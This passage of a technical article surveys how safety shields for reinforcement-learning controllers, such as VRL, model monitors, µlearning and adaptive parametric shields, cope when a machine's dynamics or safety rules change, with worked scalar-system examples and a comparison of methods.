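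For the pendulum, the experiment could be as simple as a known push at the upright position. A heavier pendulum accelerates less, so the acceleration gives the mass. If the measurement is accurate to 5%, a 1.3 kg pendulum could appear to weigh between about 1.24 and 1.37 kg, and the new proof should cover that range. But the pendulum has to move during the experiment, when neither the old proof nor a new one covers it.

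### Noticing that something has changed

Someone has to notice the change before re-synthesis can start. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) derive an automatic test for this, called a model monitor, from the model used in the safety proof. After each action, the monitor checks whether the movement observed by the sensors is possible under the model.

One of their examples is a car that can either accelerate at a fixed rate or coast. If it starts at 10 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, the model predicts a speed of 11 m/s and a distance of 5.25 m. If the sensors show 10.7 m/s, the monitor reports a violation. A theorem prover generates the monitor's formula and a proof that it is correct. A formula this exact would raise constant false alarms with real sensors, so a practical version needs some tolerance.

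Fulton and Platzer prove that a learning agent stays safe as long as it chooses only verified actions and the monitor reports no violation. Once the monitor reports one, the agent may try any action, because the verified actions came from a model that no longer fits the real system.

The test used a simulation of a car following another car. With a probability of 5%, the simulator suddenly changed the distance between the cars in a way that the model didn't allow. Out of about 12,800 starting positions, the policies learned with monitors crashed from only 3 to 7, depending on how long the agent trained, while ordinary learning led to crashes from more than 10,500. However, the policies learned with monitors were mostly very cautious, and from over 12,000 positions the car fell so far behind that it lost the car in front.

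In one variant, the agent responded to each violation by trying to return to states that fit the model. With shifts at 50% of steps, the number of positions that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34. With shifts at 5% of steps, the change made almost no difference.

VRL's shield already predicts the next state at every step. To serve as such a monitor, it would only have to compare each prediction with the state that follows. The natural tolerance is the disturbance bound from the proof, because the proof covers the observed step as long as the difference stays within that bound.

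A monitor like this can miss a change while the system stays near equilibrium. In the scalar example with an assumed k of 2 and a real one of 4, the prediction is wrong by 0.2s. If the sensor is accurate to 0.02, the error is undetectable while s stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Similarly, a heavier pendulum that stands almost upright may look normal until something knocks it. The monitor also can't detect a change in the safety specification, such as a new obstacle or a stricter angle limit, because these changes don't affect how the machine moves. Someone has to supply the new specification to the shield.

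Even an early alarm may leave little time. Suppose the monitor detects the wrong k when s is 0.3. Under the old backup program, the state grows by 10% per step and becomes unsafe after 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds. VRL takes minutes to build a new shield, so the machine needs another safe response in the meantime, such as stopping or switching to a controller already verified for the new conditions.

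## Is the old network still worth keeping?

A new shield stops the old network from causing accidents in the changed environment, but it doesn't make the network better at its task. For example, a network trained on a light pendulum still balances a heavier one as if it were light.

In their change experiment, Zhu and colleagues simulated 1000 runs of 5000 steps in each new environment. They counted how often the old network failed on its own and how often the new shield had to override it:

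| Change | Failures without a shield | Interventions | Share of all decisions | Interventions per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, longer pole | 3 | 8 | 0.0002% | 3 |
| Pendulum, heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 0.17% | 114 |
| Pendulum, longer | 76 | 7,060 | 0.14% | 93 |
| Car, new obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 2.2% | 534 |

The shields prevented all of these failures. The cart-pole network hardly needed one, while the car's shield overrode about one decision in 46. If most of the car's interventions came in the 203 runs that would otherwise have failed, the backup program drove for about five of the 50 seconds in each of those runs.

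The experiment does not show how well the shielded networks performed. Zhu and colleagues report how quickly the system settles for their 15 main benchmarks, but not for the four changed environments. The intervention counts are a poor measure of performance, because the shield acts only when the next state would leave the invariant. A network that let the heavier pendulum lean at 10° forever might never trigger an intervention.

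### When the network keeps pushing

In the platoon of eight cars, interventions piled up even though the environment had not changed. The network failed 40 times on its own, but the shield intervened 1,080 times, or 27 times per failure. After each correction, the network chose another unsafe action at the next step, and it took several corrections to bring the cars to a state the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues attribute the interventions to the network rather than an overcautious shield, because they found that every state where the shield intervened was unsafe.

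After a change, the shield can keep overriding the old network forever. Take the scalar system s′ = s + 0.1(ks + a) again, with k = 4, the backup program a = −6s and an invariant from −1 to 1. The old network still behaves like a = −3.5s, so the state grows by 5% per step. When the next state would pass 1, the shield applies the backup program instead, which shrinks the state by a fifth. The network then resumes control and the state grows again. The shield intervenes at every fifth or sixth step, and s stays between about 0.76 and 1.

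The system is safe, but it never settles. The backup program alone would bring s from 0.8 to below 0.01 in 20 steps, so here it works better without the old network. The real pendulum networks were not this bad, since their shields intervened less than once in 500 decisions.

Control engineers call this back-and-forth chattering, and it also happens on real machines. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone with a network trained without a safety filter, a component that corrects unsafe actions as a shield does. When they added the filter after training, the drone followed its planned path poorly. A network trained with the filter flew the drone more smoothly and followed the path better.

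### Is the network or the shield to blame?

A high number of interventions doesn't always mean that the network is bad. On an oscillator with 18 state variables, the shield intervened 93,703 times, and Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The other 24,000 or so were unnecessary. The researchers attribute them to the search for the backup program, which penalises unsafe states so heavily that avoiding them takes priority over resembling the network.

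A higher-degree certificate can reduce the number of interventions, because its invariant can cover more of the safe states. In a separate test on the pendulum, going from degree four to degree eight cut interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. On the self-driving car, it cut them by only 4%, while the computing time the shield added to each run rose from 7% to 27%.

An engineer can find out whether to fix the network or the shield by replaying the shield's interventions in simulation. Shi and colleagues call an intervention necessary if the system would have become unsafe without it. If most interventions are necessary, the network needs work. If most are unnecessary, a less restrictive shield may be enough, and retraining the network would address the wrong problem.

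### Does the network still beat the backup program?

The backup program can run the system by itself, so the old network is only worth keeping if the two together do better than the program alone. Shi and colleagues measured the average number of steps that their eight systems took to settle:

- **Network alone:** 13.3 steps
- **Network with the AEGIS shield:** 23.6 steps
- **Backup program alone:** 25.1 steps

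Adding the shield removed most of the network's advantage over the program. The shielded network settled the system only 6% sooner, even in the environment the network was trained for.

However, these figures are hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' other results. Their shields intervened about 0.3 times per run on average. To add 10.3 steps to the average run, each intervention would have to delay settling by more than 30 steps, which is longer than the program takes to settle the system from scratch. Perhaps the average for the network alone leaves out failed runs, which would make the network look better than it is.

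Zhu and colleagues' results favor the network more. On the self-driving car, the shielded network needed 146 steps and the program 514. In the median benchmark, the program took 36% longer. But a DC motor settled in 11.9 steps with the shielded network and 12.2 with the program, so the network added almost nothing there, even without a change in the environment or safety rules.

The override rule may explain part of the difference between the two tools. A network can outperform the program only by acting differently, and AEGIS limits how far the network's actions may differ from the program's, while VRL doesn't.

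A change in the environment would probably shrink the network's lead over its backup program, because only the new backup is built for the new conditions.

### Retraining under the new shield

The new shield can also help train a better network. If it is active during training, the network can try bad actions without the system becoming unsafe. This makes it possible to train on the real machine, if the shield's model of that machine is right.

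Xiong and Jagannathan trained networks this way on 24 systems. Ordinary training with PPO broke the pendulum's safety rule 1,437 times and the safety rule for a drone in changing wind 864,467 times. Training under a shield broke no rules on any system. After training, the shielded networks also earned more reward than the ordinary ones on 19 of the 24 systems, and they earned 2.65 times as much on the pendulum. They did worse on some of the larger systems, earning 60% as much on one made of four cart-poles.

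A shield can improve performance because the network has to learn only its task, not how to stay safe as well. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an adversary. The shielded agent learned the task quickly, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low.

But Xiong and Jagannathan's comparison doesn't settle whether an old network is worth keeping. Their ordinary networks had no shield during or after training, so the results don't separate the benefit of training with a shield from the benefit of having one. Separating them would require a comparison with a network that was trained without a shield and given one later.

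Training under a shield can also hide how bad a rejected action was, as the scalar system shows. At s = 0.97 the network proposes an action of about −3.4, the shield replaces it with −5.82, and the state moves to 0.776. The same thing would have happened if the network had proposed 0, a much worse action. The reward is therefore the same for both proposals and doesn't show that one was closer to being acceptable.

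Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues solve this by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. In the example, the correction is 2.42 for the first proposal and 5.82 for the second, so the second proposal's penalty is almost six times as large. The network can then learn to stop making proposals that the shield has to correct. The weight of the penalty needs tuning, and the penalty does not guarantee that the network will learn to propose only safe actions.

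It also matters which action the training algorithm records. PPO learns from the current network's own choices, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that such algorithms must record the action the network proposed, even if the filter replaced it. The network then learns what happens when it proposes that action. Xiong and Jagannathan also used PPO but recorded the action the system carried out. Their results were still mostly good, but an engineer copying their method should probably test both versions.

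### How good can a shielded network get?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not limit final performance. If a network becomes optimal while training under the filter, the two together perform as well as the best possible safe controller. In experiments on simulated robot tasks, the networks broke no safety rules during training, and their final performance matched or beat that of networks trained without a filter.

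The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action would take the system to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. VRL's shields are stricter because a certificate can miss some of the safe states. Suppose the scalar system is unsafe from 1.5 and its task is to stay as close as possible to 1.2. If the invariant ends at 1, no amount of training can get the system past 1. A better certificate, s² − 2, for the same backup program extends the invariant to about 1.41, so the system can reach 1.2.

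So it can pay to improve the shield along with the network. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, built a tool called REVEL that alternates between the two. It starts with a hand-made shield that has a safety proof, and then repeats three steps:

1. It trains a neural network to imitate the shield's backup program.
2. It improves the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield active.
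3. It builds a new backup program that imitates the improved network and the shield together, and proves the new program safe.

In the third step, REVEL splits the state space into smaller regions and fits a separate linear law to each, so the program can follow the network more closely. REVEL never has to verify the network itself.

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with a version that kept its first shield throughout. REVEL did better on four of ten benchmarks, two of them by a large margin. In one test, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. REVEL's car braked later and got closer than the car with the fixed shield. In another, the system had to go around an obstacle. With the fixed shield, its path had a visible kink where the shield intervened, while REVEL's path was smooth.

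The drawback is the time spent on shield synthesis. On eight of the ten benchmarks, building and proving shields took 87% of the total time on average. One of the obstacle tasks took almost nine hours, but only 72 minutes of that went to training the network. The pendulum needed less than two minutes of shield synthesis in a 23-minute run.

REVEL assumes a fixed model of the environment, so after a change an engineer would have to supply the new model and a first shield for it. VRL could probably provide that shield, since its backup programs in all four change experiments were single linear laws, which REVEL can use. REVEL's safety argument also holds for any network, so the engineer could skip REVEL's first step and start from the old network instead of a new one. Anderson and colleagues did not test this.

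The old network may be a poor starting point if the shield overrides it often. Anderson and colleagues point out that the network learns nothing useful while the shield is acting, and their bound on REVEL's shortfall grows with the probability of an intervention. For the car with the new obstacle that probability was only 2.2%, but the interventions presumably happened near the obstacle, where the network had something to learn.

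### Keep, fine-tune or replace?

It makes sense to build the new shield first, because its proof stays valid if the engineer replaces the network later. The engineer can then simulate the changed system with the shielded old network and with the backup program alone, and measure how well each does the actual task. Zhu and colleagues already had everything needed for this test in 2019.

If the old network clearly outperforms the backup program and the shield rarely intervenes, there is little reason to change the network. The cart-pole network looks like the best of the four to keep, although its performance with the longer pole is unknown. Sometimes the user can't change the network. Shi and colleagues mention networks bought from other companies, whose weights the user can't access. The user can still put a shield around such a network, or switch the network off if the backup program does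 better.

Fine-tuning suits a machine that has changed slightly but still has the same task. In the scalar example, slightly strengthening the network's response, from −3.5s to something beyond −4s, stops the chattering. A similar change would probably work for the heavier pendulum. During fine-tuning, the machine can keep working under the new shield, using whichever of the two controllers did better in simulation. Training a small controller can now take seconds when the equations are known, so avoiding it saves much less time than it did in 2019.

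A new network is better when the old one lacks information it needs. If the car's network receives only the heading and the distance from the centre of the road, it can't detect an upcoming obstacle. Fine-tuning could teach it to always keep to one side, but not to swerve at the right moment. It may also be easier to start again if the new rules forbid what the old network was trained to do, for example if it was rewarded for swinging a pendulum and now has to keep it still.

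Any network trained under a shield should keep one after training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that the network may come to depend on the shield and perform badly without it. The network could also have trouble after the next change, because the rebuilt shield may override actions that the old one allowed.

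## What are the alternatives to rebuilding the shield offline?

VRL needed 581 seconds to build a shield for the heavier pendulum. At 0.01 seconds per step, the controller makes 58,100 decisions in that time, and no proof covers them unless the old certificate passes a re-check. Xiong and Jagannathan's method would shorten the gap to about 82 steps, or 0.82 seconds, but even that can be too long. An uncontrolled 1 m pendulum falls from a 20° lean to the horizontal in about 0.7 seconds.

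### Switching to the new shield

A car or a train can stop while VRL builds the new shield, but a drone in mid-air needs an interim controller, even if that controller only keeps it hovering.

By the time the new shield is ready, the state may be outside the new invariant. In the scalar system s′ = s + 0.1(ks + a), suppose k has risen from 1 to 4, and the new shield has the backup program a = −6s and an invariant from −1 to 1. If the state has reached 1.2, the certificate doesn't cover it, but the engineer can run the model forward from 1.2 under the new program. One step takes the state to 0.96, which is inside the invariant, and the system never reaches the limit of 1.5. This check takes almost no time because it covers one starting state, or a small range of them if the sensor is inexact. The backup program can then run alone until the state is inside the invariant, when the network can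 act again.

Sometimes the shield is ready too late. If the motor can only produce actions between −2 and 2, no controller can bring the state s back from above 0.5, so even a correct shield can't help if s has already drifted to 0.6. A rule change can cause the same problem immediately. For example, a pendulum leaning at 35° violates a new 30° limit before any shield can act.

An engineer can prepare for the switch when setting up the synthesis. The initial states S0 can be the states where the interim controller holds the machine, such as a pendulum within 5° of upright, instead of the machine's normal starting states. Condition 2 then guarantees that all of these states are inside the new invariant. A smaller S0 also makes the search easier.

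The operator also has to replace the backup program, the certificate and the model in the override rule between the same two control steps. Under the new certificate, the old program a = −3s would move the system from 0.95 to 1.045, outside the invariant.

### One shield for a range of conditions

A shield doesn't need to be rebuilt if its proof already covers the new conditions. Xiong and Jagannathan's pendulum shield, for example, is safe for any disturbance of up to 0.015 per step. A change in the machine can count as a disturbance too, because the proof depends only on how far the actual next state is from the predicted one.

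Suppose a 1 m, 1 kg pendulum leans at 20° and moves outwards at 20° per second under VRL's backup program for the 90° limit. By a rough calculation, an extra 0.3 kg weakens the effect of the program's push by about 0.0144 radians per second per step. If the bound of 0.015 is in the same units, it just covers this change, for which VRL needed 581 seconds. But it leaves almost no room for wind, and it would be too small at a larger lean, where the program pushes harder.

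This bound cannot be raised much, since noise of 0.0175 already reduced the pendulum's proof to a partial guarantee. When Xiong and Jagannathan raised the noise for a drone in wind as well, the shielded drone broke its safety rule 1,076 times during training.

The unused part of the noise bound lets the network deviate from the backup controller. At each step, the shield compares two boxes of possible next states. One contains the states that the network's action could lead to under the real noise, and the other contains those that the backup controller's action could lead to under the noise assumed in the proof. The network may act if its box fits inside the other one or inside the region of initial states. If the real noise is 0.010 and the proof allows 0.015, the predicted next states may differ by up to 0.005 in each variable. If a change in the machine uses up the whole bound, the network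 can act outside the initial region only if its action leads to exactly the same predicted state as the backup controller's.

A proof can cover much larger changes if it uses what the engineer knows about them. In the scalar system, the backup program a = −(k + 2)s moves the state from s to 0.8s for every value of k, so s² − 1 is always a valid certificate. The engineer can write this proof once, with k as a symbol. After a change, they only have to put the new value of k into the program and the override rule. Someone still has to measure k, and the motor must be strong enough for the largest value.

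*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) develops this idea into verification-preserving model updates. Each update takes a model and its proof script, a list of instructions for a theorem prover, and returns a changed model with a script that proves the new model safe.

The simplest update replaces symbols with measured values. For a car approaching an obstacle, the proof relies on keeping a distance of more than v²/(2B), where v is the speed and B is the braking rate. At 10 m/s, this distance is 10 m if the braking rate is 5 m/s², and 12.5 m if wear reduces the braking rate to 4 m/s². Another update adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the controller's safety margins to match. A third changes a stationary obstacle to one that moves in a circle, and makes the robot keep clear of the whole circle. A fourth needs no initial model, because it learns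 linear dynamics from recorded runs and derives a controller and a proof from them.

Unlike VRL, these updates reuse the old proof. But someone has to program each kind of update, and computing the new proofs takes time. Fulton and Platzer therefore find it easiest to apply the updates at design time, producing a whole set of models with proofs before the machine starts.

### Discarding models that don't fit

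The machine then has to work out which of these models is right. Fulton and Platzer do this with an algorithm called µlearning, which repeats three steps:

1. It discards every model that contradicts the last observed movement.
2. It finds the actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
3. It lets the learning agent choose one of these actions.

Suppose the candidates for the scalar system are k = 1, 2 and 4, all with the invariant −1 ≤ s ≤ 1. At s = 0.9, the action may be at most 0.1 if k is 1, −0.8 if k is 2 and −2.6 if k is 4. The agent has to obey the strictest limit, so it might choose −3. For that action, the three models predict next states of 0.69, 0.78 and 0.96. If the sensors show 0.78, only k = 2 remains, and the agent no longer has to obey the limit for k = 4.

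Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. No observation can contradict an accurate model, so the system never discards it. Every action the agent takes is therefore safe under that model, and so it is also safe in reality.

This assumes that some action is always safe under all the remaining models. If one candidate had the motor wired backwards, the agent could have no such action near the edge of the invariant, where a push to the left might keep the system safe under one model and endanger it under another.

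Wrong models that remain in the set make the agent overcautious, so a second version of µlearning favours actions that help distinguish between the models. It eventually eliminates all the wrong ones with probability 1, provided that in every state some safe action can rule out each of them. The scalar system doesn't meet this condition, because at s = 0 all three models predict the same next state for any action. The agent therefore can't learn anything about k until the system moves.

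In one experiment, a simulated car followed another while an unknown factor changed the effect of the following car's acceleration commands. The factor varied between episodes but not within them. Over 1000 training episodes, µlearning had no crashes, while Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method had 204. µlearning also earned more reward. In a second experiment, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might stay on the pavement or step onto a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of candidates when the car moved from one task to the next.

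That reset matters for changes during operation, because µlearning otherwise never brings back a discarded model. If k starts at 1 and later rises to 4, the agent may already have discarded the model with k = 4. The safety theorem does not cover this case, because no single candidate model is accurate throughout.

If none of the candidate models is right, the algorithm can fail badly. Suppose the real k is 3. The action −3 moves the state from 0.9 to 0.87, which fits none of the three models, so µlearning discards them all. The published algorithm then allows every action, because it has no model left to rule any out.

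An engineer could fix this with one extra rule, such as stopping the machine or returning to the actions safe under all the original candidates. The second option would work in this example. The next state for k = 3 always lies between those for k = 1 and k = 4, so any action safe for both is also safe for k = 3.

### Narrowing the unknowns during operation

A list of candidates is awkward for a quantity like mass, which can have any value in a range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the quantity in the proof as a symbol and gives the shield upper and lower bounds on it. The proof is finished before the machine starts. As measurements tighten the bounds during operation, the shield becomes less restrictive.

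One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Suppose full braking is a command of −1 m/s² and the shield starts with the bounds θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.2. Full braking then guarantees a deceleration of at least 0.6 m/s², so a train moving at 20 m/s needs up to 333 m to stop. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.95 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, the distance falls to 222 m and the train can brake later.

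Changing the bounds never causes a handover problem, because Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never make a safe state unsafe. If the train could stop in time under the old bounds, it still can under the new ones, so the shield can update its bounds at any step.

Measurements are noisy, so a bound has a small chance of being wrong. The user sets a total risk for the whole run, such as one in a million, and each update uses part of it. Once the total is used up, the bounds stay fixed and the shield continues to work. Averaging measurements makes the bounds much tighter. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an update may be wrong with a probability of one in a million, the margin is 0.475 for a bound based on one measurement and 0.0475 for a bound based on the average of 100.

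Choosing only the most favourable measurements would invalidate these probabilities. The component that decides which measurements to average therefore has no access to their values, and the shield can't reuse a measurement in a later control step.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on two train problems, a robot looking for a bridge across a river at night, and aircraft collision avoidance. The shielded agents never crashed, whereas agents without a shield crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training. On tracks with unknown slopes, agents scored 9.1 with the adaptive shield and 5.8 with a shield whose bounds stayed fixed. With fixed bounds, the robot couldn't learn to cross the river. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time.

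An expert has to write the model and the invariant, and sometimes help the theorem prover. Each unknown may vary with position, as the slope of a track does, but must not otherwise change during a run. Suppose rain lowers θ from 0.95 to 0.7 after the bounds have tightened. The shield still uses a stopping distance of 222 m, but the train now needs about 308 m. Tightening the bounds is always safe, but the engineer would now have to widen them, which brings back the handover problem because the train might already be too close to the stopping point.

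### Repairing the specification

A change can make the machine's rules impossible to follow. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that changes the rules automatically and then builds a new shield from them. The rules are written as a specification that combines assumptions about how the environment behaves with guarantees that the system must meet as long as those assumptions hold. The method requires a finite number of states, so a pendulum's continuous states would first have to be divided into a grid.

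One example is a mine pump that must run after the water gets high, to prevent flooding, and stay off after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other, and the original shield has no valid action.

When a monitor detects a broken assumption, the system pauses the agent and starts a repair. A learning program first weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. If the guarantees are still achievable, the system builds a new shield. Otherwise, the program weakens the guarantees too. For the mine, it changes the first rule so that the pump must run after high water only if there is no methane.

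With the repaired shield, the network met all the guarantees in tests where the original assumption was false. It scored −765, compared with −1,018 for a fixed controller built from the repaired specification. The shield overrode 19% of the network's decisions. Without a shield, the network scored better, at −672, but never met the guarantees.

Georgescu and colleagues also tested the method on a video game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Below a certain level, the oxygen fell twice as fast as the specification assumed. The original shield failed in every test, while the repaired one always kept the submarine supplied with oxygen. The repaired shield's average score was 59, compared with 76 for a shield built with the correct oxygen model from the start. This difference may be due to chance, since the scores varied widely over the five training runs.

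These success rates refer to the repaired guarantees, which can be weaker than the original ones. Weakening them is reasonable for the mine, where the original rules can't all hold. But an engineer would probably not want a program to raise a Segway's 30° lean limit on its own.

Pausing while a program repairs the specification is another problem for physical machines. Unlike a video game, a pendulum keeps falling during the repair. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repairs could become slow for large specifications.

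They also argue that the new shield can always succeed from the current state at handover, because the new assumptions fit everything observed so far and the new guarantees are no stricter than the old ones. It's not clear that this is enough. A submarine might have followed every rule so far but already be too deep to surface once its oxygen starts falling faster. The repair would have to check that the guarantees are achievable from the submarine's current position, not just from the start of the game.

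### Learning the new dynamics

The remaining methods for changed dynamics give up some of the proof to gain speed or flexibility. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, by Shih, Meier and Rai, starts from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates how close the system will get to danger from each state if the controller does its best to stay safe. The calculation usually requires a grid over all possible states, and one paper they cite reports that it took three days for a system with four variables. They describe earlier work that saves time by starting from the old values and updating them only where the robot discovers new obstacles, but this still needs the grid.

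Shih and colleagues do without a grid. Before the robot starts, they train a neural network to avoid danger in simulations with many different masses. The network receives the mass as an input, so it doesn't need retraining when the mass changes. While the robot is running, the method repeats the following steps:

1. It simulates this safety network from the current state with each plausible mass.
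2. If every simulation stays far enough from danger, the robot may take any action. Otherwise, the safety network takes over.
3. It updates the estimated mass from the observed movement.

They compared this with a safe set based on a fixed, wrong mass. The two did about equally well from random starting positions, where the robot rarely came close to an obstacle. In harder situations with a large error in the mass, the new method avoided the obstacle more often:

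| Robot | Fixed mass | Updated mass |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 85% | 99.5% |
| Arm with three links | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Quadrotor | 85% | 95% |

The three-link arm still hit the obstacle in most of these runs. The theorem behind the method assumes a finite list of possible masses that includes the true one, and it covers only a limited time ahead. The decision rule checks whether the safety network could keep the robot safe starting from its current state. If so, it allows any action, even one that could move the robot to a state where the network can no longer keep it safe. VRL's shield avoids this by checking the next state.

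The calculation took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds per step on these three robots. That is far quicker than building a new shield with VRL, but a machine that needs a decision every hundredth of a second would go through 10 to 25 control steps in that time.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) describes a method that doesn't need equations for the system. It trains a set of neural networks in advance on recorded movements and predicts the next state as a weighted sum of their outputs. When friction or mass changes, only the weights in this sum have to change, and the method can recalculate them quickly from recent movements by least squares.

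If the robot is close to an obstacle, the shield considers several actions proposed by the policy and predicts where each one would lead. It then subtracts a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. For example, with a target failure rate of 2% and 100 recent errors, standard conformal prediction uses the 99th smallest error. The shield picks one of the actions that still look safe, or the least dangerous one if none do.

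Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the average share of unsafe steps, provided that the margins fail no more often than intended. If a safe action is always available, the limit equals the target failure rate. A 2% target would still allow 20 unsafe steps in a run of 1000, whereas VRL's proof allows none. The shield also usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so it may not intervene until a fast car can no longer brake in time.

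In tests on simulated robots, gravity, mass and friction were outside the range used for training. The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid danger, achieved high rewards with few unsafe steps, without receiving the changed parameters that the competing methods were given as inputs. Computing time per run rose by 5% to 45%. If a run has 1000 steps, this is less than 2 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough for the pendulum.

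This shield relies on a policy that can produce several different actions for the same state, but a network trained with DDPG always produces the same one. To use the shield with one of VRL's old networks, the engineer would have to add random variation or another source of candidate actions.

### When the machine is safe but stuck

Even with an up-to-date shield, the old policy can keep choosing actions along a blocked route, and the shield then has to stop it each time. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* by Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) deals with this problem.

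The Dyna-Q algorithm learns from both real steps and steps simulated with a model of the environment. It stores an estimated value for each action in each state. When the policy's next few actions aren't all safe, the shield copies the values for nearby states and updates the copy in simulation. The simulation includes the shield's corrections, so the updated values favour actions that are both safe and useful.

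Jin and colleagues tested this in small grids of up to 49 cells. In one test, they put new obstacles across the agent's learned route. With an ordinary shield that replaced unsafe moves with a stop, the agent never reached its goal. With the new shield looking one step further ahead, the agent found a path about 6% longer than the best one. In the other test, a gate on the learned route opened at the third time step. With the new shield, the agent again came within about 6% of the best path, while a retrained agent took 35% more steps than necessary because it went the long way round.

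Each step took about one second to compute, which would be far too slow for a pendulum. More importantly, Jin and colleagues assume that a safe controller and an accurate safety model already exist for the changed environment. Their method is therefore an alternative to retraining the policy, but it still needs something like VRL to provide the new proof.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Time to adapt | Guarantee | Changes covered |
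|---|---|---|---|
| VRL, rebuilt offline | 239 to 581 s | Unlimited time, if the new model is right | Any change the engineer can describe, if the search succeeds |
| Disturbance bound (Xiong and Jagannathan) | None | Full safety up to the bound | Small deviations in a linear model |
| Candidate models (Fulton and Platzer) | From one step | Full safety if one candidate is accurate | Changes listed in advance |
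| Adjustable bounds (Feng and colleagues) | Gradual, with no interruption | Safety with a chosen probability | Unknowns that stay fixed during a run |
| Specification repair (Georgescu and colleagues) | A pause for the repair | Full compliance with the repaired rules | Broken assumptions in finite models |
| Online safe sets (Shih and colleagues) | 0.10 to 0.25 s per step | Limited time, if the true value is on a finite list | Physical parameters such as mass |
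| Learned dynamics (Kwon and colleagues) | Under 2 ms per step | A limit on the average share of unsafe steps | Hidden parameters such as friction |
| Predictive shield (Jin and colleagues) | About 1 s per step | Full safety, if someone supplies the new safe controller | Blocked routes in small grids |

The methods with the strongest guarantees adapt quickly because they rely on proofs done in advance for the changes they cover. VRL does its proof after a change occurs, so it can handle changes that nobody expected, but only once someone has described them.

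An engineer can combine the two. Suppose k in the scalar system is normally 1 but might rise as high as 4. The backup program a = −6s is safe for every k in this range, with the same invariant from −1 to 1. If a monitor detects that the system no longer behaves as if k were 1, the shield can immediately switch to this program and allow the network's actions only if they are safe for every k from 1 to 4. The switch is sound as long as the state is still inside the invariant.

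The machine can then keep running while the engineer measures k and VRL builds a more specific shield. If k is 2, the highest action allowed at s = 0.9 rises from −2.6 to −0.8. The system is already safe under the wider shield, so the rebuild only has to give the network more freedom, and whether that takes ten seconds or ten minutes no longer matters much.
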